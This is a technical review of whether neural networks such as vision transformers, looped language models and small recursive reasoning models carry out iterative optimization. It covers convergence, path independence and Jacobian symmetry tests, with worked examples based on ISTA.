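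The match between internal states is more relevant but fairly loose. The cosine similarity between the surrogates' states and the original ones was mostly above 0.7. At 0.7, the difference between two states of equal length is still 77% as long as each state.

The surrogate's blocks also don't repeat exactly the same step. A small added network receives the layer's position and adjusts how strongly the block changes each coordinate. This raised the three-block surrogate's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development. An optimizer's step size can also vary by layer, so the adjustment isn't a serious objection if the target is an optimizer, but it gives the surrogate some freedom to imitate layers that differ.

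In the most important control, a set of smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, surrogates reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. This is probably because random residual layers make simple changes that another network can easily imitate. An untrained network has learned no algorithm, so a good fit alone cannot show that training produced one.

When Jacobs and colleagues randomly skipped layers while training the original network, the states in different layers became more similar and the surrogates fit better. A network trained this way has to work with a varying set of layers, so training favors interchangeable layers even if the task does not require iteration.

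A fitted surrogate shows that a network with a few repeated blocks can approximate the original's states on images like those in the experiment. It doesn't show that the original layers have similar weights or compute similar functions on other states. The surrogate has its own weights, and a single block, if flexible enough, can act differently depending on the state it receives.

### How both findings can hold

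Lippl and colleagues found that residual networks do not learn iterative methods, while Jacobs and colleagues found that a vision transformer behaves like a few repeated blocks. The two groups studied different architectures and tasks, and they also defined iteration differently. Lippl and colleagues required both repetition and convergence. Their networks scored high on repetition but failed on convergence because extra steps did harm. Jacobs and colleagues' Block-Recurrent Hypothesis fixes the number of times each block runs, so it doesn't predict what extra steps would do.

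A network that adds a tenth of the answer ten times would meet both papers' criteria. One block applied ten times reproduces all the network's states exactly, but an eleventh application overshoots the answer. Jacobs and colleagues also report that DINOv2's states grow steadily in length with depth, so they don't settle at a fixed point in the ordinary sense, although their directions do stabilize.

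### One block trained from the start

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet with a single block that runs 12 or 24 times. They compared these with ordinary models that had the same width and used the same amount of computation.

| State width | Block applications | Accuracy with separate blocks | Accuracy with one block | Parameters (millions), separate / one |
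|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 / 2.5 |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 / 8.6 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 / 14.6 |

At the larger widths, one repeated block did nearly as well as 12 or 24 separate ones. At the smallest width it did much worse, and repeating it 18 times instead of 12 made little difference. Accuracy recovered to 78.1% with six distinct blocks, each used twice.

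These models show that good accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require different weights at different depths, which makes repetition in ordinary vision transformers more plausible. They aren't direct evidence of it, because their weight tying is imposed rather than learned.

The models also help test whether reusing weights means repeating the same computation, because they run the same attention heads and weights at every step. Byra and colleagues found that the shared block did different things at different steps. In the model with a width of 768, accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. Attention focused on the main object most accurately around the middle of the computation, then became less accurate while classification continued to improve.

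To test whether the steps relied on different parts of the weights, the researchers split each weight matrix into independent directions and removed the less important ones. When they removed 60% of the directions in the matrix that determines what information attention passes on, the model's accuracy was about 54% if they chose the directions separately for each step, but about 23% if they used the same choice for all steps. Using the directions chosen for one step at a different step also hurt performance.

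The same weights can therefore carry out distinct stages of computation, because what the block does depends on the state. This is the main reason to be careful with surrogates. A shared block that imitates seven layers may have learned to apply one operation seven times, or to apply different operations depending on the state. A researcher could look for the difference by repeating Byra and colleagues' pruning test on the surrogate.

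### Weights that change gradually with depth

Layers could also form an iterative process without being identical, if each one differed only slightly from the next. One can then describe the network as a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which the state changes continuously and the layers are small steps along its path. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks of the form

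xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (1/N) f(xₙ, θₙ),

where N is the number of layers and θₙ are the weights of layer n. As N grows, each step gets smaller. If the weights also change smoothly with depth, the network's path approaches the solution of a differential equation.

Similarity between neighboring layers is a weaker form of repetition, because small differences accumulate. If neighboring layers of a 100-layer network differ by 0.01, the first and last can differ by almost 1, so the early and late layers may have little in common.

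A deep network's weights don't necessarily change smoothly from layer to layer. In one of Sander and colleagues' counterexamples, the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1, and each layer computes f = θ². Every layer adds the same amount, and the network turns an input of 0 into an output of 1. The corresponding differential equation gives 1/3 because it passes through all the weights between −1 and 1, where θ² is smaller. The example also shows that layers can perform exactly the same step even when neighboring weights are opposites.

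For residual functions of the form f(x, θ) = θx, Sander and colleagues proved that gradient training preserves smoothness if the initial loss and starting weights are small and neighboring layers start within a distance proportional to 1/N of each other. The layers stay that close throughout training because neighbors with similar weights and states receive similar gradients, so their weights change in similar ways.

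*Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to nonlinear networks. In the main setting, each block has two weight matrices. One starts at zero, and the other starts with the same random values in every layer. After any fixed amount of training, neighboring layers differ by at most K/L, where L is the number of layers. However, K can grow exponentially with training time, so the guarantee may require an extremely deep network. Another result covers unlimited training time, but it requires the width of the blocks to grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

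Both theorems show that training preserves existing smoothness, but not that it creates smoothness in networks whose layers start with independent random weights, which Marion and colleagues describe as the more common choice. Gradual change with depth is therefore weak evidence if the layers started out alike. It would be more informative if they started out unrelated, as in Savarese and Maire's experiments, where similarity appeared during training.

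Sander and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeating exactly the same step can hurt performance, as do the shared-block classifiers of Jastrzębski and colleagues. Sander and colleagues trained classifiers with tied weights in each stage, copied the weights into deeper networks that took more but smaller steps, and then let each layer's weights change separately during further training. Accuracy rose from 95.25% to 95.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 75.1% on ImageNet. Part of the gain may come from the additional training, but the gain is consistent with layers benefiting from some freedom to differ.

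### Repetition and optimization can come apart

An optimizer doesn't have to repeat the same step. Learned versions of ISTA use different step sizes at different depths, and the early and late layers of Xin and colleagues' network for clustered dictionaries do different jobs. A single shared block might therefore fail to reproduce a network that does solve an optimization problem in successive steps. If the layers' weights look different, a researcher can still check whether their updates are similar after allowing each layer its own step size.

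Layers can also repeat a step without optimizing anything. Suppose every layer rotates a two-number state by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then (1, 0) again. The layers have identical weights, so they are interchangeable and one shared block reproduces them exactly. But no objective can fall at every step, because the state returns to its starting point after four steps. The tree-climbing transformer from Brinkmann and colleagues is a trained example of repetition without an objective.

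## Run the network longer and disturb its state

When repeated, ISTA's step approaches a solution and stays there, whereas the 90-degree rotation goes around in a circle and a block that adds a tenth of the answer overshoots on its eleventh run. If a network has a block that can run more than once, a researcher can find out which of these it resembles by running the block more times than in training and disturbing the state along the way.

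### The procedure

Let F be the block and x the input. Each application replaces the state z with F(z, x). The researcher keeps x fixed and applies the block many more times than in training. At every step they record the quality of the decoded answer and the relative size of the update, which is zero at a fixed point. They need both because the state can settle on a wrong answer or keep changing while the answer stays correct.

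The researcher then repeats the run from other starting states, such as zeros, random numbers or the final state for a different input. They also add noise partway through a normal run and check whether the disturbed run rejoins the undisturbed one. The noise should vary in size and direction, since a process may recover from a small disturbance but not a large one.

The remaining measurement is the contraction factor, the ratio by which the distance to the fixed point shrinks in one step. The fixed point is usually unknown, but if the process converges at a steady rate, the researcher can get the same number by dividing the length of each update by the length of the previous one.

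Some blocks circle around a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, deal with this by moving only part of the way at each step:

z ← ηF(z, x) + (1 − η)z,

where η lies between 0 and 1. The new step has the same fixed points as F. Suppose F multiplies the error by −1.2, so the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other and gets farther away each time. With η = 0.5 the factor becomes −0.1, and the state converges quickly. The method doesn't help if the error grows without changing sign, because a factor of 1.2 only falls to 1.1.

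### The contraction factor of ISTA

In the two-column example, ISTA's updates shrink at two different rates.

| Step | Estimate | Length of update | Ratio to previous update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.656, 0.219) | 0.1326 | |
| 3 | (0.727, 0.148) | 0.0994 | 0.75 |
| 7 | (0.871, 0.004) | 0.0315 | 0.75 |
| 8 | (0.887, 0) | 0.0172 | 0.55 |
| 9 | (0.895, 0) | 0.0078 | 0.46 |
| 10 | (0.898, 0) | 0.0029 | 0.375 |

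Both rates follow from the objective. A gradient step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 minus the step size times the curvature in that direction. While both coefficients are active, the estimate moves along (1, −1), where the curvature is 0.4, so the factor is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75. In this phase it approaches (0.9375, −0.0625), which would be the solution if the penalty kept decreasing as the second coefficient fell below zero. Thresholding stops the second coefficient at zero in step 8. After that, only the first coefficient changes, and the curvature along it is 1, so the factor is 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375. The ratios at steps 8 and 9 lie between the two rates because they compare updates from both phases.

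The speedup is informative because a plain gradient step on a squared error can't produce it. Such a step shrinks the error fastest in the directions of high curvature, so the remaining error lies increasingly in the slow directions and the ratio can only rise. A falling ratio means that the step itself changed, here because one coefficient became inactive. The hypothesis also predicts no speedup for the input (0, 1), where the solution is (−0.5, 1) and both coefficients stay active, so the ratio should remain at 0.75. Finding both rates in a network, each on the right inputs, would be much stronger evidence for this objective than convergence alone.

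The size of a push matters too. If the researcher raises the second coefficient from 0 to 0.2 at the solution, the coefficient takes four steps to return to zero. Thresholding removes a push of less than 0.067 from that coefficient in one step, so small pushes alone would not reveal the slower rate.

### Networks that settle, and networks that run for longer

In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun reported that networks with tied weights tend to approach a fixed point as they get deeper, if every layer also receives the input. They replaced the stack of layers with the equation z* = F(z*, x), where F is the repeated block, x is the input and z* is the network's internal state. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of steps needed to solve this equation depends on the block's contraction factor and the difficulty of the input.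 These models often use a numerical root-finder, which can also find fixed points that repeated application of the block would move away from, so a researcher should run the block itself before concluding that its state returns to them.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether extra steps let a network solve harder problems. The researchers trained networks with one repeated block on small problems. One task was to mark, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (the running parity). Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved only about a third of 40-bit strings at around their trained depth, but more than 90% with extra steps. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations. However, the researchers scored each network at the iteration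 where its confidence was highest, which can hide damage from further steps.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks often collapse when they run for too long, a failure they call overthinking. To address this, they gave the block a fresh copy of the input at every step and sometimes started training from a partial solution at a random iteration, so the network couldn't rely on counting steps. With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes.

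Bansal and colleagues then ran the maze networks for 50 iterations, by which point a network had solved its maze, and set its whole state to zero. The network solved the maze again. When they instead replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for the maze it was receiving as input. These results are strong signs of convergence, although the networks were partly trained to recover from imperfect states.

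### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned the swapping experiment into a score. A process is path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same behavior from any starting state. To measure this, they ran the network on several inputs, swapped the final states between inputs, and ran it again from the swapped states. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states, so 1 means the starting state made no difference. They also searched for starting states that would do the most damage.

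| Task | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 mazes, path-dependent network | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 13 × 13 mazes, path-independent network | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 64-bit strings, path-dependent network | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 64-bit strings, path-independent network | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Across many networks, those with higher path-independence scores did better on harder problems when given enough steps. Training with random starting states raised both the score and the accuracy, and penalizing path independence lowered both. This suggests that path independence itself helps networks use extra steps.

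A path-independent process doesn't have to reach a fixed point. One of Anil and colleagues' maze networks ended in a limit cycle, a loop of states repeated indefinitely, and still solved 99.98% of mazes. With a different solver, it ended in another cycle and did about as well. This network would have failed a test that required its updates to shrink to zero.

Path independence also requires the block to receive the input at every step. Otherwise, only the starting state contains the problem, and a result that doesn't depend on the starting state can't depend on the problem either. This limits the use of restarts on standard transformers, because replacing the whole running state would erase the problem along with the estimate. A researcher has to find the part of the state that holds the estimate and disturb only that part.

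### Looped language models

A looped language model is a transformer that applies the same group of layers several times before predicting the next token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on 256 mathematical word problems and measured, at every layer, the distance between the state in each loop and the state in the last loop. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to a looped design. In Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with four loops, the state kept drifting.

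In the models that converged, each layer settled at its own fixed point. Suppose a loop consists of a layer that halves a number and a layer that adds 1. From any starting number, the state ends up alternating between 1 and 2, so it keeps changing from layer to layer even after the loop has converged. A researcher must therefore compare each layer's output with the same layer's output one loop earlier, not with a neighboring layer's.

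Within each loop, the layers went through similar stages to those of an ordinary transformer, with early layers mixing information between tokens and later ones refining the prediction. So the iterate in such a model is more likely to be the state after a whole loop than the state after one layer. In Huginn, the information a simple predictor could extract from the state improved over roughly the first ten loops and then leveled off.

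Almost every token converged. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did something else, such as orbiting. A long system prompt describing the assistant's personality raised this share to 0.14%. The exact shares depend on thresholds the researchers set by inspecting the plots.

Blayney and colleagues also tested models with random weights, which is the most important control. Most of the untrained 12-layer designs approached fixed points when every loop received the input, and none did without it. Convergence in a looped language model is therefore weak evidence that training produced a solver, since the architecture alone can cause it. In one untrained design without repeated input, the state grew without limit but appeared to converge when they measured only its direction.

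One experiment isolated the effect of stability by training small Parcae models that differed only in ρ, the share of the state that each loop carries directly to the next. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, predictions stayed about as good when the model ran for up to 128 loops, but with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

### The dispute over fixed points

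Developers disagree about whether looped language models should converge. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps. One, which includes the developers of Ouro, uses a small, constant number of loops and does not rely on fixed points. The other, which includes Huang and colleagues, trains models to approach fixed points and runs them for more loops.

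Their case for fixed points is mostly about saving memory. A transformer stores information about earlier tokens, called keys and values, to use when processing later ones. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. If the states converge, it can keep only the last set and use it in all loops. Reusing the last set is also a perturbation test, because the early loops then receive information from a later stage than they did in training. Huginn's accuracy on math problems barely changes, while Ouro's collapses.

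In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on how they trained the model. A model trained with exactly five loops and corrections passing back through all of them did not learn a fixed point. Running it for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25%, and sharing the last keys and values raised it by 21%. When the corrections passed back through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 2% and 3%, probably because those two loops then had to improve whatever state they received, without help from changes to the earlier loops.

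Models trained at a single depth predict best at that depth, whereas models trained at varied depths divide their training among several. At 1.6 billion parameters, the fixed-depth model solved 50.6% of grade-school math problems when it stored all its keys and values, but only 21.2% when it shared the last set of them. Huang and colleagues' best model, trained at varied depths, solved 47.9% with sharing and needed a third of the memory. They trained only one model per configuration, so small differences may be due to chance.

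*Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why extra steps can fail. Ouro rescales its state after every loop. On yes-or-no questions about logic circuits, where guessing would score 50%, the 2.6-billion-parameter version was right 64.2% of the time at its trained four loops and 58.3% at 32. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell to zero by the fourth loop because the model no longer answered in the right format. The state's length stayed within about twice its value after one loop, so the state had not exploded.

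Yet small models trained without rescaling from the start did at least as well as models trained with it, and better beyond the trained depth. Viakhirev and colleagues concluded that the loop has to match the one used in training. When they removed the rescaling from small models trained with it, retraining the decoder recovered a third of the lost accuracy, and also retraining the last layer of the block recovered all of it. Researchers should check whether a new decoder can still recover the answer before they treat a failure after extra steps as evidence against iteration.

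These results show that a model can reach a good answer in a fixed number of steps without having a fixed point. A network can also predict a fixed point without iterating. Huang and colleagues trained a small network without a loop to predict the state that their looped model would reach when reading a prompt. Using this network lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point for the smallest model and 4.5 points for the largest.

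Training can also make a model's own refinement step nearly unnecessary. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) combine a transformer that proposes an answer with a module that refines the proposal to a fixed point. During training, the proposals moved so close to the fixed point that removing the refinement caused little loss. A normal run of such a model would show almost no refinement even if the module still worked. Restarting the module from a poor state could reveal whether it does.

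### Small recursive reasoning models

Some of the most detailed work on convergence is on small models that solve puzzles by updating an internal state. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes TRM as a simplification of HRM to a single two-layer network.

HRM's training method assumes that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail. On very hard Sudokus like those in its training data, HRM kept its correct answers. On Sudokus with only a row or a single cell missing, it often found the correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one, staying stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem. A model that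 has a fixed point on familiar problems may therefore lack one on unfamiliar problems, even easier ones.

Ren and Liu also found that averaging over many puzzles can make sudden jumps look like gradual refinement. HRM's average error fell smoothly with each step. On a single puzzle, the error typically stayed flat for many steps and then dropped to zero almost at once, and the average was smooth because the drop came at different steps on different puzzles. Some failed runs settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer. Ren and Liu interpret these false solutions as local minima of the number of rule conflicts in the grid, and conclude that HRM guesses until it finds a state that works by chance.

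Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable picture of TRM in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They ran two versions on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. The attention version solved 875 puzzles at some point. It never lost the solution to 859 of them, and it lost but later recovered the other 16. Its state changed sharply at the step where it solved a puzzle and much less afterward, while on unsolved puzzles the state kept changing.

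They then used the Jacobian to measure how small pushes grow or shrink in one step. At step 512, on solved puzzles, a push along the direction in which the state was already moving typically shrank to about 0.3 of its length, while a push in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. The state can still recover from a push that grows in one step. If each step turns (0, 1) into (27, 0) and (27, 0) into (0, 0), a push of (0, 1) grows 27-fold and disappears one step later. In the attention version, pushes in the most sensitive direction died out within 16 steps, but they lasted longer in the other version.

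ISTA never magnifies a disturbance to its state. Its matrix S is symmetric, so a direction that grew once would keep growing. The 27-fold growth is therefore evidence against plain gradient descent on the recorded state, although an optimizer that works in other coordinates could produce that growth.

Settling is a useful but unreliable sign of success in these models. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study of HRM, compared 93 solved and 107 failed Sudokus and found that the solved runs converged while the failed ones wandered. In mazes, HRM made one large correction followed by small adjustments. But *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows a Sudoku run that had nearly stopped moving at a wrong answer, and a run on another puzzle, Light Up, that cycled through three states with a correct answer.

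### Convergence, useful computation and optimization

The cases in this table show that a process can converge, benefit from extra computation, or optimize something without doing all three. Researchers often treat these three findings as one.

| Process | State settles | Extra steps help | Optimizes an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrained looped transformer that receives its input at every loop | Often | No | No |
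| Anil and colleagues' maze network with a limit cycle | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Bit-by-bit parity calculation | Yes | Yes | No |

The parity calculation is the most important case because it passes every test in this section. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the correct running parity is 1, 0, 0, 1. At each step, every position takes its own input bit and flips it if its left neighbor's output at the previous step was 1.

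| Step | State | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Whatever the starting state, the first position is correct after one step, the second after two, and so on. The process therefore reaches the same fixed point from any start and recovers from any disturbance. Longer strings need more steps, so extra computation helps on harder problems.

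However, the calculation doesn't compare alternatives or follow a score. After step 1, only the second bit is wrong, so a process guided by the number of wrong bits would flip that bit and finish. Instead, step 2 corrects the second bit but makes the third, which was already right, wrong. The error moves along the string until it passes the end.

The trained parity networks seem to do something similar. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their network settled the bits in order, from the start of the string to the end. When Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after the network had finished, the recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved closer to the end. A correction that travels along the string at a steady speed would produce this pattern.

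Every process that finishes reduces some quantity at every step, such as the number of steps it has left. Finding such a quantity for the parity calculation therefore explains no more than saying that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. To show that a network optimizes, a researcher has to propose an objective on other grounds and test whether it predicts the updates.

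## Test whether the step descends an objective

The parity calculation reaches the same fixed point from any start, but it doesn't optimize anything. To distinguish such a process from a solver like ISTA, a researcher has to examine how each update depends on the state. For gradient descent, where each update is the negative gradient of an objective times a step size, calculus provides an exact test that doesn't require guessing the objective first.

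### The symmetry test

Let F be the step, with the input held fixed, so that the update at state z is F(z) − z. The Jacobian J of F records how much each output coordinate changes when a researcher nudges each coordinate of the state. For a gradient step,

F(z) = z − t∇E(z) and J = I − tH,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. The second derivative with respect to z₁ and z₂ is the same in either order, so H and J are both symmetric. In ISTA's gradient step on the two-column example, raising the first coefficient by 0.01 lowers the second by 0.00375, and raising the second has the same effect on the first. In the 90-degree rotation, raising the first number raises the second, but raising the second lowers the first. No gradient step could do this.

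The converse is Poincaré's lemma. If a smooth update field has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere on a simply connected region (one where any loop can be shrunk to a point without leaving the region), the field is the gradient of some function. One can compute this function by integrating the updates along any path from a reference state, because symmetry guarantees that all paths to the same point give the same total. The lemma can fail on a region with a hole. On the plane without its origin, the field (−b, a)/(a² + b²) at the point (a, b) has a symmetric Jacobian, but following it leads around the origin and back to the start. It can't be the gradient of a function, because that function would have to increase along the whole loop and still return to its starting value.

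Trained networks are rarely exactly symmetric, so researchers use a score. One splits the Jacobian into a symmetric part Jₛ = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part Jₐ = (J − Jᵀ)/2 and computes

C = (‖Jₛ‖² − ‖Jₐ‖²) / (‖Jₛ‖² + ‖Jₐ‖²).

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. If the state is too large to compute the full matrix, a researcher can pick random directions u and v and compare u·(Jv) with v·(Ju), which are equal when J is symmetric. In a residual network, the score should use only the update's Jacobian, J − I, because a large identity part makes any layer look symmetric.

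### Proximal operators

ISTA also contains a soft-thresholding step, which has no derivative at the threshold. This step solves a small optimization problem of its own. The proximal operator of a penalty φ maps a point y to the x that minimizes

½‖y − x‖² + φ(x),

so it looks for a point with a low penalty that is still close to y. Soft-thresholding with threshold θ is the proximal operator of θ‖x‖₁.

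Moreau showed that a map is the proximal operator of a convex penalty exactly when it is a gradient (or, at kinks, a subgradient) of a convex function and never increases the distance between two points. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, showed that dropping the distance condition gives the proximal operators of all penalties, convex or not. For example, doubling a number increases distances, but it is the proximal operator of the nonconvex penalty −x²/4. For a smooth map on an open convex region, the remaining condition is that the Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

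Their result also allows a researcher to recover the penalty, up to a constant:

φ(f(y)) = y·f(y) − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y).

For soft-thresholding of a single number, ψ(y) is ½ max(|y| − θ, 0)². If the output x is positive, the input was x + θ. The formula then gives (x + θ)x − ½x² − ½x² = θx, which is the absolute-value penalty θ|x| for positive x.

A function of one number meets the condition for being a proximal operator if its output never falls as its input rises. ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, meets this condition. Finding a proximal operator that acts on each coordinate separately is therefore weak evidence that a network is performing optimization.

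The condition is harder to meet when coordinates interact. Gribonval and Nikolova examined rules that shrink each coefficient according to the total energy of its neighborhood. Engineers had used these rules successfully, but two of them are generally not the proximal operator of any penalty. In one, the effect of coefficient j on coefficient i depends on the energy around i, while the reverse effect depends on the energy around j. The two effects match only if the coefficients form separate groups that share one neighborhood.

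### An objective that did not explain its algorithm

A dispute about image restoration shows the symmetry test at work. Romano, Elad and Milanfar had proposed using an existing denoiser f, a program that removes noise from images, to solve harder problems such as deblurring. Their algorithms repeatedly adjust an image x to fit the measurements and to reduce the difference x − f(x). They presented this as minimizing an objective that contains the regularizer

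ρ(x) = ½ x·(x − f(x)).

The explanation requires the gradient of ρ to be x − f(x). Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, calculated the gradient and found

∇ρ(x) = x − ½f(x) − ½Jᵀx,

where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. This equals x − f(x) only if J is symmetric and if brightening the image slightly brightens the output in proportion. They also proved that if J is not symmetric, no other regularizer has the gradient x − f(x) either.

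They then measured six denoisers on 17 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The table shows their asymmetry measure converted to the score C. The last column gives the squared error of the assumed gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

| Denoiser | Symmetry score | Error of the assumed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| DnCNN (neural network) | 0.99 | 1.76 |
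| TNRD (neural network) | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Non-local means | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| BM3D | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Median filter | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The assumed gradient was wrong for all six. Wavelet thresholding has a symmetric Jacobian, so some regularizer does have the gradient x − f(x), but that regularizer isn't ρ because the brightness condition fails. The same failure causes most of the error for DnCNN, whose Jacobian is nearly symmetric. Passing the symmetry test therefore shows that an objective exists, but a researcher still has to check whether a proposed formula for it is correct.

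Reehorst and Schniter also ran the algorithm with the median filter on a photograph of a starfish. The image approached a fixed point, but the objective that the algorithm was said to minimize did not decrease. They proposed interpreting the result as a balance between two forces, one toward the measurements and one toward more plausible images. As *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) notes, this interpretation doesn't require a symmetric Jacobian.

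The training task can also produce a high score. Reehorst and Schniter point out that the denoiser with the lowest possible average squared error has a symmetric Jacobian. As a network trained to remove noise approaches this ideal, its Jacobian should therefore become more symmetric, even if the network computes the answer directly. *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* (2015) found that the Jacobians of networks trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits also became more symmetric during training, although nothing in the architecture required it.

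Engineers can also build symmetry in. A gradient-step denoiser uses a network to compute a single number g(x) and returns x − ∇g(x). A learned proximal network is the gradient of a network designed to be convex in its input, so by Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem it is the proximal operator of some penalty. When applied repeatedly, both are useful planted solvers for checking whether a method recovers the right objective.

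### Optimizers that fail the test

The symmetry test can reject a real optimizer. Take the gradient step for the squared error in the two-column example, with a step size of 1 for the first coefficient and 0.5 for the second. This is preconditioning with the matrix P = diag(1, 0.5), and the Jacobian is

J = I − PWᵀW = [[0, −0.6], [−0.3, 0.5]].

The off-diagonal entries differ, so this step is not a gradient step on any function. Yet it lowers the squared error from every state except the minimum. If g is the gradient, the error changes by

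−g·Pg + ½ (Pg)·WᵀW(Pg),

which is negative for every nonzero g with these numbers. The test fails only because of the choice of coordinates. Multiplying the second coefficient by √2 turns both off-diagonal entries into −0.42, and the step becomes an ordinary gradient step. A researcher who decodes an estimate from a network has no guarantee of choosing the coordinates in which its steps look symmetric.

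ISTA itself fails the symmetry test when the test covers the whole step. Near the solution (0.9, 0), thresholding holds the second coefficient at zero, so the Jacobian has the rows (0.375, −0.375) and (0, 0). Nudging the second coefficient changes the first, but not the other way around. The gradient step and the thresholding each pass when tested separately, but combining two symmetric operations generally gives an asymmetric one. To test them separately, the researcher would have to know where the gradient step ends and the thresholding begins.

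An asymmetric Jacobian shows that a layer is not a plain gradient step, but the layer's fixed point can still minimize an objective. For example, the preconditioned layer above has an asymmetric Jacobian, and its fixed point is the minimum of the squared error. This limits a claim in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) about deep equilibrium models, which output the fixed point of a repeated layer. If the layer is a gradient step on an energy (another word for an objective), its fixed points are exactly the points where the gradient is zero. The paper adds that a general layer has an asymmetric Jacobian and therefore computes an equilibrium that minimizes no energy.

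### What eigenvalues can exclude

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they give a less strict test. For the preconditioned step they are about 0.74 and −0.24. An error along the first eigenvector shrinks by about a quarter per step, while an error along the second changes sign and shrinks faster.

Both eigenvalues are real, as they must be when P is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that it never turns the gradient step uphill. PH then has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½HP^½, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. The same argument covers ISTA, whose eigenvalues at (0.9, 0) are 0.375 and 0. A pair of complex eigenvalues would mean that small errors spiral around the fixed point. If the researcher has recorded the full state, finding such a pair rules out gradient descent, ISTA and every preconditioned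 version with such a P.

The measurement has to take place at a fixed point. If the preconditioner varies with the state, as it does in many practical optimizers, the Jacobian has an additional term. This term is proportional to the gradient, so it disappears only where the gradient is zero.

Momentum changes the conclusion, because the next step then depends on the last two estimates:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − t∇E(zₖ) + m(zₖ − zₖ₋₁).

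The full state consists of both estimates. In a direction with curvature c, its eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − (1 + m − tc)λ + m = 0.

For the squared error in the two-column example, with t = 0.625 and m = 0.5, all four eigenvalues are complex. Each has magnitude √0.5, or about 0.71, so the error shrinks faster in the long run than under plain gradient descent, whose slowest factor is 0.75. The error spirals because the optimizer repeatedly overshoots the minimum. With a fixed m, all complex pairs have magnitude √m, which a researcher could check for. This matters for trained networks because *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies transformers that learn momentum when they write out intermediate steps. Solvers that minimize over some variables and maximize over others, like those of Hadou and Ribeiro, can also have complex eigenvalues.

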